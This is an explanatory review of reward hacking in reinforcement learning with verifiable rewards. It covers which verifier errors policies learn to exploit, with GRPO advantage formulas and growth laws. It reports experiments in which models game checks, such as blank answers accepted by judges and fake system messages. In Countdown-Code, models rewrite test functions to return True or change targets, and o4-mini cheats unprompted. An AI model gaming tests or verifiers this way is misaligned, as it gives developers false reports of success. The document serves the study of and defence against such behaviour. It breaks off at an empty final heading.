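# Which verifier errors a policy learns to exploit: discoverability, input-independence and cost

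## What is a verifier exploit, and why are only some grading errors learned?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a machine can check. The model writes an answer, a program or a second model accepts or rejects it, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more frequent. Developers first used RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, and now also use it for science, medicine and open-ended writing. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the name. It kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model, a network that predicts what people prefer, with a verification function.

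The checks can be wrong. An equality test may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a language model acting as grader may accept a blank answer. Wrong acceptances are more worrying because training optimises for acceptance. If the checker keeps accepting one kind of wrong answer, the model can end up producing almost nothing else. Yet many of these errors remain in the checker throughout training, and the model never learns to exploit them.

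### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and the starting policy is that model before its first update. The verifier is the program or model that determines whether a response earns reward. At each training step, the trainer draws a batch of tasks, and the policy samples several responses to each task, with some randomness so that they differ. The verifier compares each response with a trusted reference, such as an answer key, and returns 1 for accepted or 0 for rejected. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make rewarded responses more probable and unrewarded ones less probable, and the next step starts from the updated policy.

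*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI on its reasoning models, describes a training run of 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each question. That makes more than five million graded responses. The policy is never shown a worked solution during this process. It learns from its own samples, so it can't be rewarded for a response it never writes, whether that response is a valid proof or a cheat.

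*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, sorts verifiers into three families. Answer matchers extract the final answer and test whether it is equivalent to the reference. Execution-based checkers run what the policy wrote, for example by running a program against a test suite. Model-based verifiers, here called judges, are language models that read the response, usually alongside a reference answer, and give a verdict.

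A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects, and a false positive is a wrong response that it accepts and rewards. Answer matchers mostly produce false negatives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular matchers on mathematics and found that over 99% of the responses they accepted were correct, but that they rejected about 14% of correct responses. Test suites tend to produce false positives, because a program has to pass only the tests that somebody wrote. Judges also tend to produce false positives. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for a judge, compared with none and 10.4% for an answer matcher. Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.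 DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, because it had observed that policies learn to game them in long training runs.

An exploit is a kind of response that earns reward through a false positive, meaning that the verifier accepts a response that is wrong by the designer's standard. The designer has to set that standard beforehand. If the aim is valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through a faulty derivation is also a false positive.

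### How verdicts become updates

Most of the experiments on exploits use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this algorithm as a cheaper alternative to methods that train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the average reward of the responses to the same task as its yardstick. Each response receives an advantage:

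advantage = (reward of the response − mean reward of its group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage applies to every token in the response, where a token is a word or word fragment that the model writes in one step. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the policy answers a hard problem eight times. Seven responses are serious attempts that reach a wrong number, and the judge rejects them. The eighth is empty, and the judge accepts it. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the empty response gets an advantage of +2.47 and each failed attempt gets −0.35. The only token in the empty response is the one that ends it, so the update makes the policy more likely to stop immediately.

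If the problem is easier and five of the seven attempts are correct, the judge accepts six responses, including the empty one. Each accepted response gets +0.54, and each of the two rejected attempts gets −1.62. If the judge accepts all eight, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no update. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the general form for a group of eight. When the judge accepts a share q of the responses, each accepted one receives √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which increases as q falls.

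These formulas contain no term for correctness. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. However, how often a false positive occurs is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors, a distinction that Gupta and Joshi apply to the whole literature. An error is random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct, not on the task or anything else about the response. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

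Suppose a verifier accepts a random 20% of wrong responses and rejects a random 10% of correct ones. A correct response then earns an average reward of 0.9, and a wrong one earns 0.2 whether it is long or short, polite or garbled. The policy can therefore raise its average reward only by being right more often. The average gain from being right is 0.7, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier. In general, this gain is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, a quantity known as Youden's J. As long as it is above zero, the reward still favors correct responses.

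Experiments mostly agree. Egashira and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on arithmetic with a verifier that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers. The model reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier. But Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, where J alone would predict only slower learning.

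Suppose instead that the error is systematic, so the verifier still accepts 20% of wrong responses, but only those that contain a certain phrase. A wrong response then earns 1 if it contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, so the policy can raise its reward by including the phrase, without solving anything. Because the accepted wrong responses share the phrase, their effects on the policy add up over many samples, whereas under random error they have nothing in common and their effects largely cancel. In the arithmetic experiments, a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python" brought the same Qwen model down to 0.6%.

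A policy can also learn to avoid a systematic false negative. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model switched to Chinese. The model still had to get the sum right to earn the reward, so such errors tend to delay learning rather than corrupt it.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger (the property that sets off the wrong verdict) often enough to reinforce it. This definition is useful because it takes the policy into account, and the same flaw can be exploitable by one model but not by another. It doesn't specify how often is enough, or address how many tasks the flaw covers and how much effort the trigger takes to produce. The evidence behind it is also skewed toward one model family, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

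### Three errors that differ

Three examples show why "systematic" is too coarse a label to settle which errors a policy learns. All three are systematic false positives.

**Error A** is a judge that accepts an empty answer on most tasks, regardless of the task. Real judges come close. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a range of judges on responses with no content. One judge, a model trained specially for verification, accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. The team had discovered the weakness when one of their training runs collapsed into producing only stock openings such as "Solution".

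**Error B** is a missing test in a single programming task. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and no test contains a repeated value. A program that sorts the list and takes the second item from the top passes every test, but on the list 5, 5, 3 it returns 5 instead of 3. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors of this sort in a public collection of short Python exercises, which has about three tests per task, compared with about 105 in an extended version. The suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out over training as random noise would. But sorting and taking the second item gets no reward on unrelated tasks, such as those about dates or prime numbers.

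**Error C** is a judge that accepts an elaborate trick on every task, such as a forged verdict written in look-alike Unicode letters and wrapped in typesetting markup. In principle this is the worst flaw, but the policy almost never writes anything like it. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 patterns known to fool judges in 76,800 responses from a policy that they had not primed to produce them. They found five instances, and the policy did not learn any of the patterns.

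Some of those 14 patterns were as simple as a single brace, so a rare exploit isn't necessarily elaborate. The same error can also fall under different types for different models. The "python" flaw that ruined Qwen3-1.7B-Base didn't harm a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because that model never wrote the word during training. Egashira and colleagues found that its learning curve was much like the one under a perfect verifier.

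### Three conditions, as hypotheses

The contrast between the examples suggests that a policy learns an exploit when three conditions hold together.

The exploit must be *discoverable*, meaning that the starting policy already produces it occasionally. Its propensity, the share of the policy's responses that contain it, measures how discoverable it is.

An exploit must be *input-independent*, meaning the verifier accepts it on many tasks, regardless of their content. Its acceptance rate measures this as the share of tasks on which the verifier wrongly accepts it.

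And it must be *cheap* compared with solving the task, in length, in effort or in the chance of failure.

| Error | Discoverable | Input-independent | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: empty answer, accepted on most tasks | yes, if the policy sometimes leaves the answer blank | yes | yes |
| B: one wrong program, accepted on one task | yes | no | hardly, as it takes about as much work as the right program |
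| C: elaborate trick, accepted on every task | no | yes | no |

If the hypotheses are right, a policy should learn to exploit error A but not the other two. It would count against them if a policy generalised from an isolated mistake like error B to cheating in general, or if exploits absent from the starting policy regularly appeared and spread. Cost is the least certain of the three conditions. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 gives an empty answer and a ten-page proof the same reward if it accepts both, so cost has to affect learning in some other way, most plausibly through how often an honest attempt fails. Cost and discoverability also overlap in practice, since short, simple outputs tend to take little effort and be easy to find by chance. An experiment has to separate the two before it can attribute an effect to either.

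### What the overall error rate leaves out

A verifier's overall error rate can be a poor guide to how much a policy will exploit it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose we audit two verifiers on 10,000 wrong responses from the starting policy, spread evenly over 1,000 tasks. The first is a judge with error A, which accepts empty answers on two thirds of the tasks and makes no other mistake. If one wrong response in a thousand is empty, the judge accepts about seven of the 10,000, a false-positive rate of 0.07%. The second is a test suite with errors like B on 100 of the tasks. On each of those tasks, half of the policy's wrong programs are the one that the suite wrongly accepts, so it accepts 500 responses, a rate of 5%. The test suite's rate is about seventy times higher, but only the judge rewards the same behaviour from task to task. A judge with error C would probably have a false-positive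 rate of zero in this audit.

The overall false-positive rate combines how often the policy gives each kind of wrong response with how often the verifier accepts it, sums over all kinds, and ignores cost. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, showed with a small experiment that this rate does not measure input-independence. Their verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer on each of 64 multiplication problems, so its false-positive rate was fixed, and they varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. On average, false positives made up a larger share of the final rewards when all 64 problems shared one accepted wrong answer than when each had its own.

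A lower false-positive rate can even accompany a worse result. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided verifier made strictly fewer kinds of mistake and started with a lower false-positive rate, but it did more damage, apparently because it pushed the policy steadily towards over- or underestimating. With both verifiers, the rate rose close to 100% as the policy learned, so the initial rate applied only to the policy before training changed it.

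Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is misleading in the same way. Huang and colleagues trained a judge to be more accurate than the model it came from, and the policy learned to exploit the improved judge but not the original. Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on hard problems, with exploits planted in the starting policy. The improved judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%, yet the policy exploited the improved judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. Accuracy does separate very bad judges from good ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges at or below 81% left the policy worse than it began, while those at or above 92% improved it. Both of the judges that Lyu and colleagues compared were above 92%.

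## How does training turn a rare rewarded mistake into a habit?

Whether an exploit grows depends on how often it earns reward and how well it does compared with everything else the policy tries. A simple model of training, in which the policy chooses among a few kinds of behaviour, gives a formula for each effect.

### Behaviours in competition

On a mathematics task, the behaviours might be working through the problem, guessing a number and leaving the answer blank. The policy picks behaviour k with probability p_k, and the verifier accepts it with probability a_k. For honest work, a_k is mostly the chance of getting the answer right. The mean acceptance m is the average of the a_k weighted by the p_k, and it equals the policy's average reward.

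The model assumes that training changes how often the policy picks each behaviour but not the behaviours themselves. This is crude, since policies also get better at mathematics. But Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a case where it nearly holds, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a small language model to respond about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised the share of responses given as Alice to almost 100%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions differed only in their labels.

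A language model computes a score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits z_k into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). Policy-gradient training moves every logit in the direction that raises the average reward. Differentiating m with respect to z_k gives the size of the move:

change in z_k ∝ p_k (a_k − m)

A behaviour therefore becomes more common on average only if the verifier accepts it at a higher rate (a_k) than it accepts the policy's responses overall (m). This is the growth condition, a_k > m. Suppose a judge accepts blank answers 60% of the time. Blank answers become more common if the policy currently earns reward on 20% of its responses, and less common if it earns reward on 80%. The same flaw can be dangerous early in training and harmless later, once legitimate answers have raised m above 60%.

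The condition also limits an exploit that is already dominant. As the exploit fills more of the policy's output, m approaches the exploit's acceptance rate and its growth stops. After that, only a behaviour with a higher acceptance rate can gain. Lyu and colleagues observed this in several runs, where a second exploit displaced the one the policy had learned first, and each time the judge accepted the second exploit more often.

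The growth condition does not depend on correctness either. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO converges to a higher success probability than the reference model's. Success here means a reward of 1, so the theorem applies whether the policy earns that reward by solving the problem or by leaving the answer blank.

### How many rewards an exploit collects

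The growth condition gives a direction but no speed. If the policy writes N responses per training step, about N × p of them contain the exploit, and the verifier accepts a fraction a of those. The expected number of rewarded exploits per step is the exposure:

exposure = N × p × a

The product of p and a is exact if the policy tries the exploit as often on tasks where it works as on tasks where it fails. Otherwise, the exact value is the average of p times a over the individual tasks.

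Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 problems. With N = 256 and some illustrative rates, the three errors from the previous section give very different results.

| Error | Propensity | Acceptance | Rewards per step | One reward every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: empty answer | 2% | 60% of tasks | 3.1 | third of a step |
| B: one wrong program | 30% on the flawed task | 1 task in 1,000 | 0.08 | 13 steps |
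| C: elaborate trick | 1 in 10 million | all tasks | 0.000026 | 39,000 steps |

The rewards for error B also arrive in bunches. The flawed task comes up about once every 31 steps, and its eight attempts then include an average of 2.4 wrong programs that get rewarded. The policy gets no reward for this mistake in the steps between.

For error C the average is misleading in another way, because a run may never produce the exploit at all. The chance that N independent responses contain no instance of it is (1 − p)^N. That chance is 0.6% for error A in a single step, but 99.2% for error C over a whole run of 300 steps, or 76,800 responses. Even in the DeepSeek-R1 run, which had more than five million responses, error C would have had a 59% chance of never appearing. These figures are for a fixed p, and training on other responses could raise p before the exploit first appears.

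Real propensities can be nearly as low. In a larger sample from the unprimed policy of Lyu and colleagues, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted every match, the policy would receive less than 0.03 rewards per step from all the patterns combined.

### How much each reward counts

As the earlier examples showed, an accepted response counts for more when acceptance is rare in its group. If the verifier accepts a share q of the group, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so an accepted response has the advantage

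(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

and a rejected one has −√(q/(1 − q)). The earlier formula for groups of eight gives values smaller by a factor of √(7/8), or 0.94, because it has 7 instead of 8 in the denominator of the variance.

When 20% of responses are accepted (q = 0.2), an accepted response gets an advantage of 2.0, or 1.87 with the correction for groups of eight. At q = 0.64 it gets 0.75, or 0.70 with the correction. These rates are close to those in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, where the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems at the start of training and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

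Rejected attempts at the exploit push back, though. If the verifier accepts the exploit with probability a, its expected advantage is

a √((1 − q)/q) − (1 − a) √(q/(1 − q)) = (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This is the growth condition again, with the group's acceptance in place of m. For error A, with a = 0.6, the expected advantage is +1.0 at q = 0.2 and −0.08 at q = 0.64, yet the exposure is 3.1 rewards per step in both cases. Exposure includes rewards but not penalties, so it is a good guide only while a is well above q.

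One run by Lyu and colleagues came close to this boundary. They had blocked the pattern that the policy learned in the original run, and the pattern with the highest exposure was then one in which the response poses as a system message. The judge accepted this pattern on 30% of problems, but the judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's responses overall. The fake system message did not become more common, and the policy instead learned a pattern that ranked third by exposure.

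### Two growth laws

How long an exploit takes to spread depends on the form of the update. Suppose there are only two behaviours, an exploit that the verifier accepts at rate a and honest work that it accepts at a lower rate b. Assume both rates stay fixed, the steps are small, and the groups are large enough to ignore sampling noise. Let p be the probability of the exploit, d = a − b, and η the learning rate.

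Under replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary theory, a type grows in proportion to its present frequency and to its lead over the average:

dp/dt = η d p(1 − p)

While the exploit's share of responses, p, is small, it grows exponentially. It rises from p₀ to one half in time ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (ηd), which grows like log(1/p₀).

The plain softmax gradient contains an extra factor of p, because it moves a logit in proportion to how often the policy picks the behaviour. The exploit's logit rises at the rate η d p(1 − p), and the logit of honest work falls at the same rate. The gap between them therefore widens twice as fast, and

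dp/dt = 2η d p²(1 − p)²

Early growth is now proportional to p², so an exploit that is ten times rarer grows a hundred times more slowly. Integrating from p₀ to one half gives a waiting time of

[1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2ηd)

For small p₀ this is about 1/(2ηd p₀), so it grows like 1/p₀.

| Starting propensity | Replicator dynamics | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9 | 28 |
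| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 1 in 10 million | 16 | 5,000,000 |

The times are in units of 1/(ηd) and are comparable only within a column, since the same learning rate need not produce the same speed under both laws. With replicator dynamics, an exploit as rare as error C would take about four times as long as one that starts at 2%. With the plain softmax gradient, it would take about 176,000 times as long, so discoverability matters far more under that law.

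Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive both forms in *Rate or Fate?*. Their equation for plain GRPO contains the squared probabilities, while an update that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy reduces to replicator dynamics when the steps are small. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), a paper on learning in games, derives the replicator form from the natural gradient, which corrects for the way softmax shrinks changes in the probabilities of rare options. In practice, according to *OpenSpiel* (2019), a description of a software library for games, such updates are not weighted by the policy's own probabilities. GRPO's updates are, because GRPO learns from what the policy samples. A rare exploit should therefore start slowly, roughly as the softmax law predicts, and the onset times that Lyu and colleagues measured scale roughly as one over exposure.

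GRPO's division by the standard deviation still leaves a rare exploit's early growth roughly proportional to p². If honest work earns a steady reward, the division only multiplies the early growth rate by a nearly constant factor. If honest work never succeeds, m is tiny and the factor becomes large. With infinitely large groups, early growth would then be proportional to p^1.5. But in a group of eight, a single accepted response gets an advantage of at most 2.47, however rare it is across all groups. When the exploit appears in well under one response in eight, the factor is therefore near its maximum, and growth is again proportional to p².

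With three or more behaviours, the softmax gradient can also slow the learning of the most rewarding one. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The mean reward is 0.149, so both of the better options satisfy the growth condition, but the logit of the 0.9 option rises more than four times as fast because the policy picks that option more often. By the time the 0.9 option dominates, the mean is near 0.9 and the best option's reward exceeds it by only about 0.1.

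*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports that the policy needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape from this state. If the 1% and the 5% are swapped, the policy gets close to the optimum within 100 iterations. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds a similar divide for reasoning patterns. Learning is comparatively fast if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best one, and can be extremely slow otherwise.

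A policy may keep using a common method for a long time even when a rarer one would earn more. It may stay with honest work that succeeds nine times in ten although an exploit would succeed every time. It may also get stuck on an exploit when the rarer, better-rewarded method is honest.

### When behaviours share parameters

So far every behaviour has had a logit of its own. In a neural network all behaviours depend on the same parameters, so an update that favours one response also shifts the others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what this does to the growth of exploits. They sort responses into correct ones, accepted wrong ones and rejected ones, and they assume that the verifier makes no false negatives. Let g_C, g_X and g_R be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct, exploiting and rejected responses,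 and let h be the share of exploits among accepted responses. Under exact gradient ascent, h rises if and only if

(g_X − g_C) · (g_C − g_R) + h |g_X − g_C|² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct responses. The second term, the hack bias, is never negative and, for given directions, increases with h, so exploits can reinforce their own growth.

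With a separate logit for each group, leakage equals −1 and the bias equals 2h. Exploits then grow relative to correct responses only if they already make up more than half of the responses the verifier accepts. Shared parameters can lower that threshold. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, when exploits started at 30% of accepted responses, their share grew, and correctness first improved and then declined. When they started at 10%, correctness kept improving throughout the recorded interval.

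They also tested a small language model on replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The verifier accepted every correct response and every copied hint, so acceptance alone doesn't explain why the model came to favor copying. A plausible reason is that copying is the same operation on every prompt, so its rewards add up across tasks.

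An exploit's initial frequency doesn't determine when it becomes a habit, because the timing also depends on the parameters and on the competition. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, such as a test function that the policy could write for itself. They recorded the step at which half of the responses exploited a loophole. Some policies that exploited loopholes more often at the start took longer to reach that point. The timing also varied widely among runs from the same starting policy, depending on the learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of responses per task.

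Some of these effects fit the simple model. Sampling more responses per task could make the takeover happen earlier, as expected if the exploit is rare and the policy must first find it. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it happen earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct responses compete with the exploit. In the growth condition, this means m is low when the exploit is already present and can spread.

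### What Youden's J averages away

Rad and colleagues use the same kind of model to ask when a noisy verifier ruins training. They treat each task as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs. The options are recurring ways of solving the task, some correct and some incorrect. The verifier accepts every correct option at one rate and every incorrect option at another, and the first rate minus the second is Youden's J. If P is the total probability of incorrect options and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the case with one option of each kind gives

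dP/dt = −η (J/σ) P²(1 − P)²

Only the sign of J determines whether incorrect answers become more or less common during training. If J is positive, they die out. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, they take over. Noise that leaves J positive should therefore affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python tasks and flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out tasks before training.

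| J | False positives | False negatives | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction around J = 0 is clear. The claim about fate is less certain, because the runs ended after 1,410 steps, before the noisy runs had caught up. The two rows at J = 0.3 also differ somewhat, which suggests the kind of error matters even when errors are random.

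For systematic errors, the more serious problem is the assumption that the verifier accepts all incorrect options equally often. An exploit is an incorrect option that the verifier accepts far more often than the rest. In an example of error A on hard tasks, the policy makes a serious attempt 98% of the time and leaves the answer blank the other 2%. A fifth of the serious attempts are right. The judge makes no mistakes on serious attempts but accepts 60% of the blanks. It therefore accepts only 1.5% of all wrong responses, and J is 0.985, which is nearly perfect. But blanks earn an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for serious attempts, so training makes blanks more frequent.

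| Blank answers | Correct answers | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.6% | 1.5% | 0.985 |
| 50% | 10% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 60% | 0.40 |

J remains well above zero while correct answers almost disappear. Egashira and colleagues also found in their experiments that J did not predict which systematic errors would ruin a run.

The example also differs from the model of Rad and colleagues in treating a serious attempt as one behaviour with a fixed 20% chance of success. In their model, the policy can choose a correct answer directly. The judge would accept that answer every time, its logit would at first rise about 20 times as fast as that of the blanks, and it would eventually replace them. Real policies fall between these cases, because they can't choose a correct answer directly but training can make them correct more often. For error A, the outcome then depends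 on whether honest attempts come to succeed more than 60% of the time before blank answers replace them.

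## Where does a policy's readiness to try an exploit come from?

The growth laws above take an exploit's starting propensity as given. A language model assigns every possible string a probability above zero, so it could in principle produce any exploit, but those probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. An exploit's probability depends on the pretraining text, the fine-tuning data, the prompt, the sampling temperature and the policy's ability to carry the exploit out.

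### Starting frequency and speed

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how much a policy's starting point matters. The researchers asked a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different arbitrary word in each run. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 responses per step.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
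|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that rare exploits spread slowly but are never safe to ignore. Waiting times grew less steeply than the 1/p₀ that the plain softmax law predicts. "Copper" was five times rarer than "midnight" and took 2.5 times as long.

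The conclusion goes beyond what the data support. All six starting rates are consistent with a sample of 640 stories. "Tuesday" would have appeared only once in a sample that size, so the lowest rates are imprecise. Even at one story in 640, the policy would earn a reward about every five steps. The experiment tested nothing as rare as error C, which occurs at a rate of one in ten million.

Other runs ended before the policy learned a rare exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B against it. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. The exceptions were bonuses for blessing phrases in an instruction-following task and for a particular format in medical answers. The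 researchers suspect that the policy hardly ever produced these patterns and would have needed many more training steps to find them.

### Text about cheating

A model can pick up a tendency to reward hack, or earn reward in ways the designer did not intend, from text that only describes reward hacking. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They continued the pretraining of several models on synthetic documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set described a Claude that often reward hacks, the other a Claude that never does, and neither contained demonstrations. On tasks that invited reward hacking, the rate in a Haiku model rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second.

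They also looked for a rarer and more blatant exploit. The model saw the code that would grade its Python program, including comments about a flaw that let the program overwrite the test function. The original model attempted this in 0.02% of cases, the model trained on the first set in 0.09%, and the one trained on the second set in 0.01%. Only the model trained on the first set succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. At 256 responses per training step, that is about one rewarded overwrite every 13 steps.

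More realistic post-training brought the overwrites back to zero or close to it, but some effect of the documents may have survived. In a further experiment, models went through supervised training that left very little reward-seeking reasoning, and then reinforcement learning in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. Those trained on the first set of documents ended up reasoning about reward much more often. Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary. They used around 100 million tokens of such text, so it is unclear how much a few articles in an ordinary pretraining corpus would matter.

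### Countdown-Code

Fine-tuning data can have a stronger effect, because it can show the exploit itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment to measure this. The policy has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. It receives two Python files. `solution.py` holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` holds the function that checks the answer. The policy must return both files.

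The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A response counts as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. The policy can rewrite the test so that it always returns True, or it can change the numbers or the target to fit an expression it has already found. It has to write out both files anyway, so either hack takes only a small edit.

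Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open Qwen and Llama models directly with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the arithmetic. All eight could use the same loophole on every problem, so the difference can't come from the verifier alone.

The team then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. About 1.2% of the solutions were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find an answer. The fine-tuned models still hacked at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, but several learned the exploit within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at hacking rates of 80% to 90%. Each step had 32 problems with eight responses to each, so a policy that hacked as often as its fine-tuning data would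 produce about three hacks per step, roughly the exposure of error A.

Even then, the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining or later training may explain this, but they do not test it.

The hacks were in the data because the team had followed a common practice and kept every solution that passed its test. Such a filter can't remove these hacks, since passing the test is exactly what they achieve. It can even concentrate them. If a share h of the teacher's solutions are hacks that always pass, and honest attempts pass with probability s, the share of hacks after filtering is

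h / (h + (1 − h)s)

If 1.2% of solutions are hacks and 20% are honest and correct, filtering raises the share of hacks from 1.2% to 5.7%. In Countdown-Code, nearly all of the roughly 16,000 solutions passed the filter, so the overall effect was small. But on a problem that o4-mini could not solve honestly, only a hack could pass.

To see how the amount of contamination matters, the team built fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 solutions and swapped honest ones for hacks. In all three of the small models they tested, hacking took off latest with 5% contamination. The approximate levels it reached were:

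| Model | 5% hacks | 10% and 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Khalifa and colleagues attribute the effect to the proportion of hacks rather than their number. This comparison can't separate the two, because every set has 2,000 solutions, so raising the proportion from 5% to 10% to 20% also raises the number from 100 to 200 to 400. The larger dataset provides better evidence. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on 15,599 solutions that included nearly 190 hacks, but reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 that included only 100. The larger set also held many more honest solutions, which may have made honest work more competitive. That could also explain why Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% with the 5% set, although it had reached about 60% without fine-tuning.

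### Which exploit the policy learns

Fine-tuning seems to have determined the form of the exploit as well as its frequency. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it rewrote the test almost every time. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, never touched the test and always changed the target.

In one problem, both models had to reach a target of 57 using the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. After some failed attempts, the 7B model replaced the test with a function that returns True. The 3B model calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. The problem has an honest solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10, but neither model found it.

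The two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. But the 7B model used the same exploit that o4-mini had used. o4-mini's cheating included changing the checking code or making it return True.

### Transfer and mitigation in Countdown-Code

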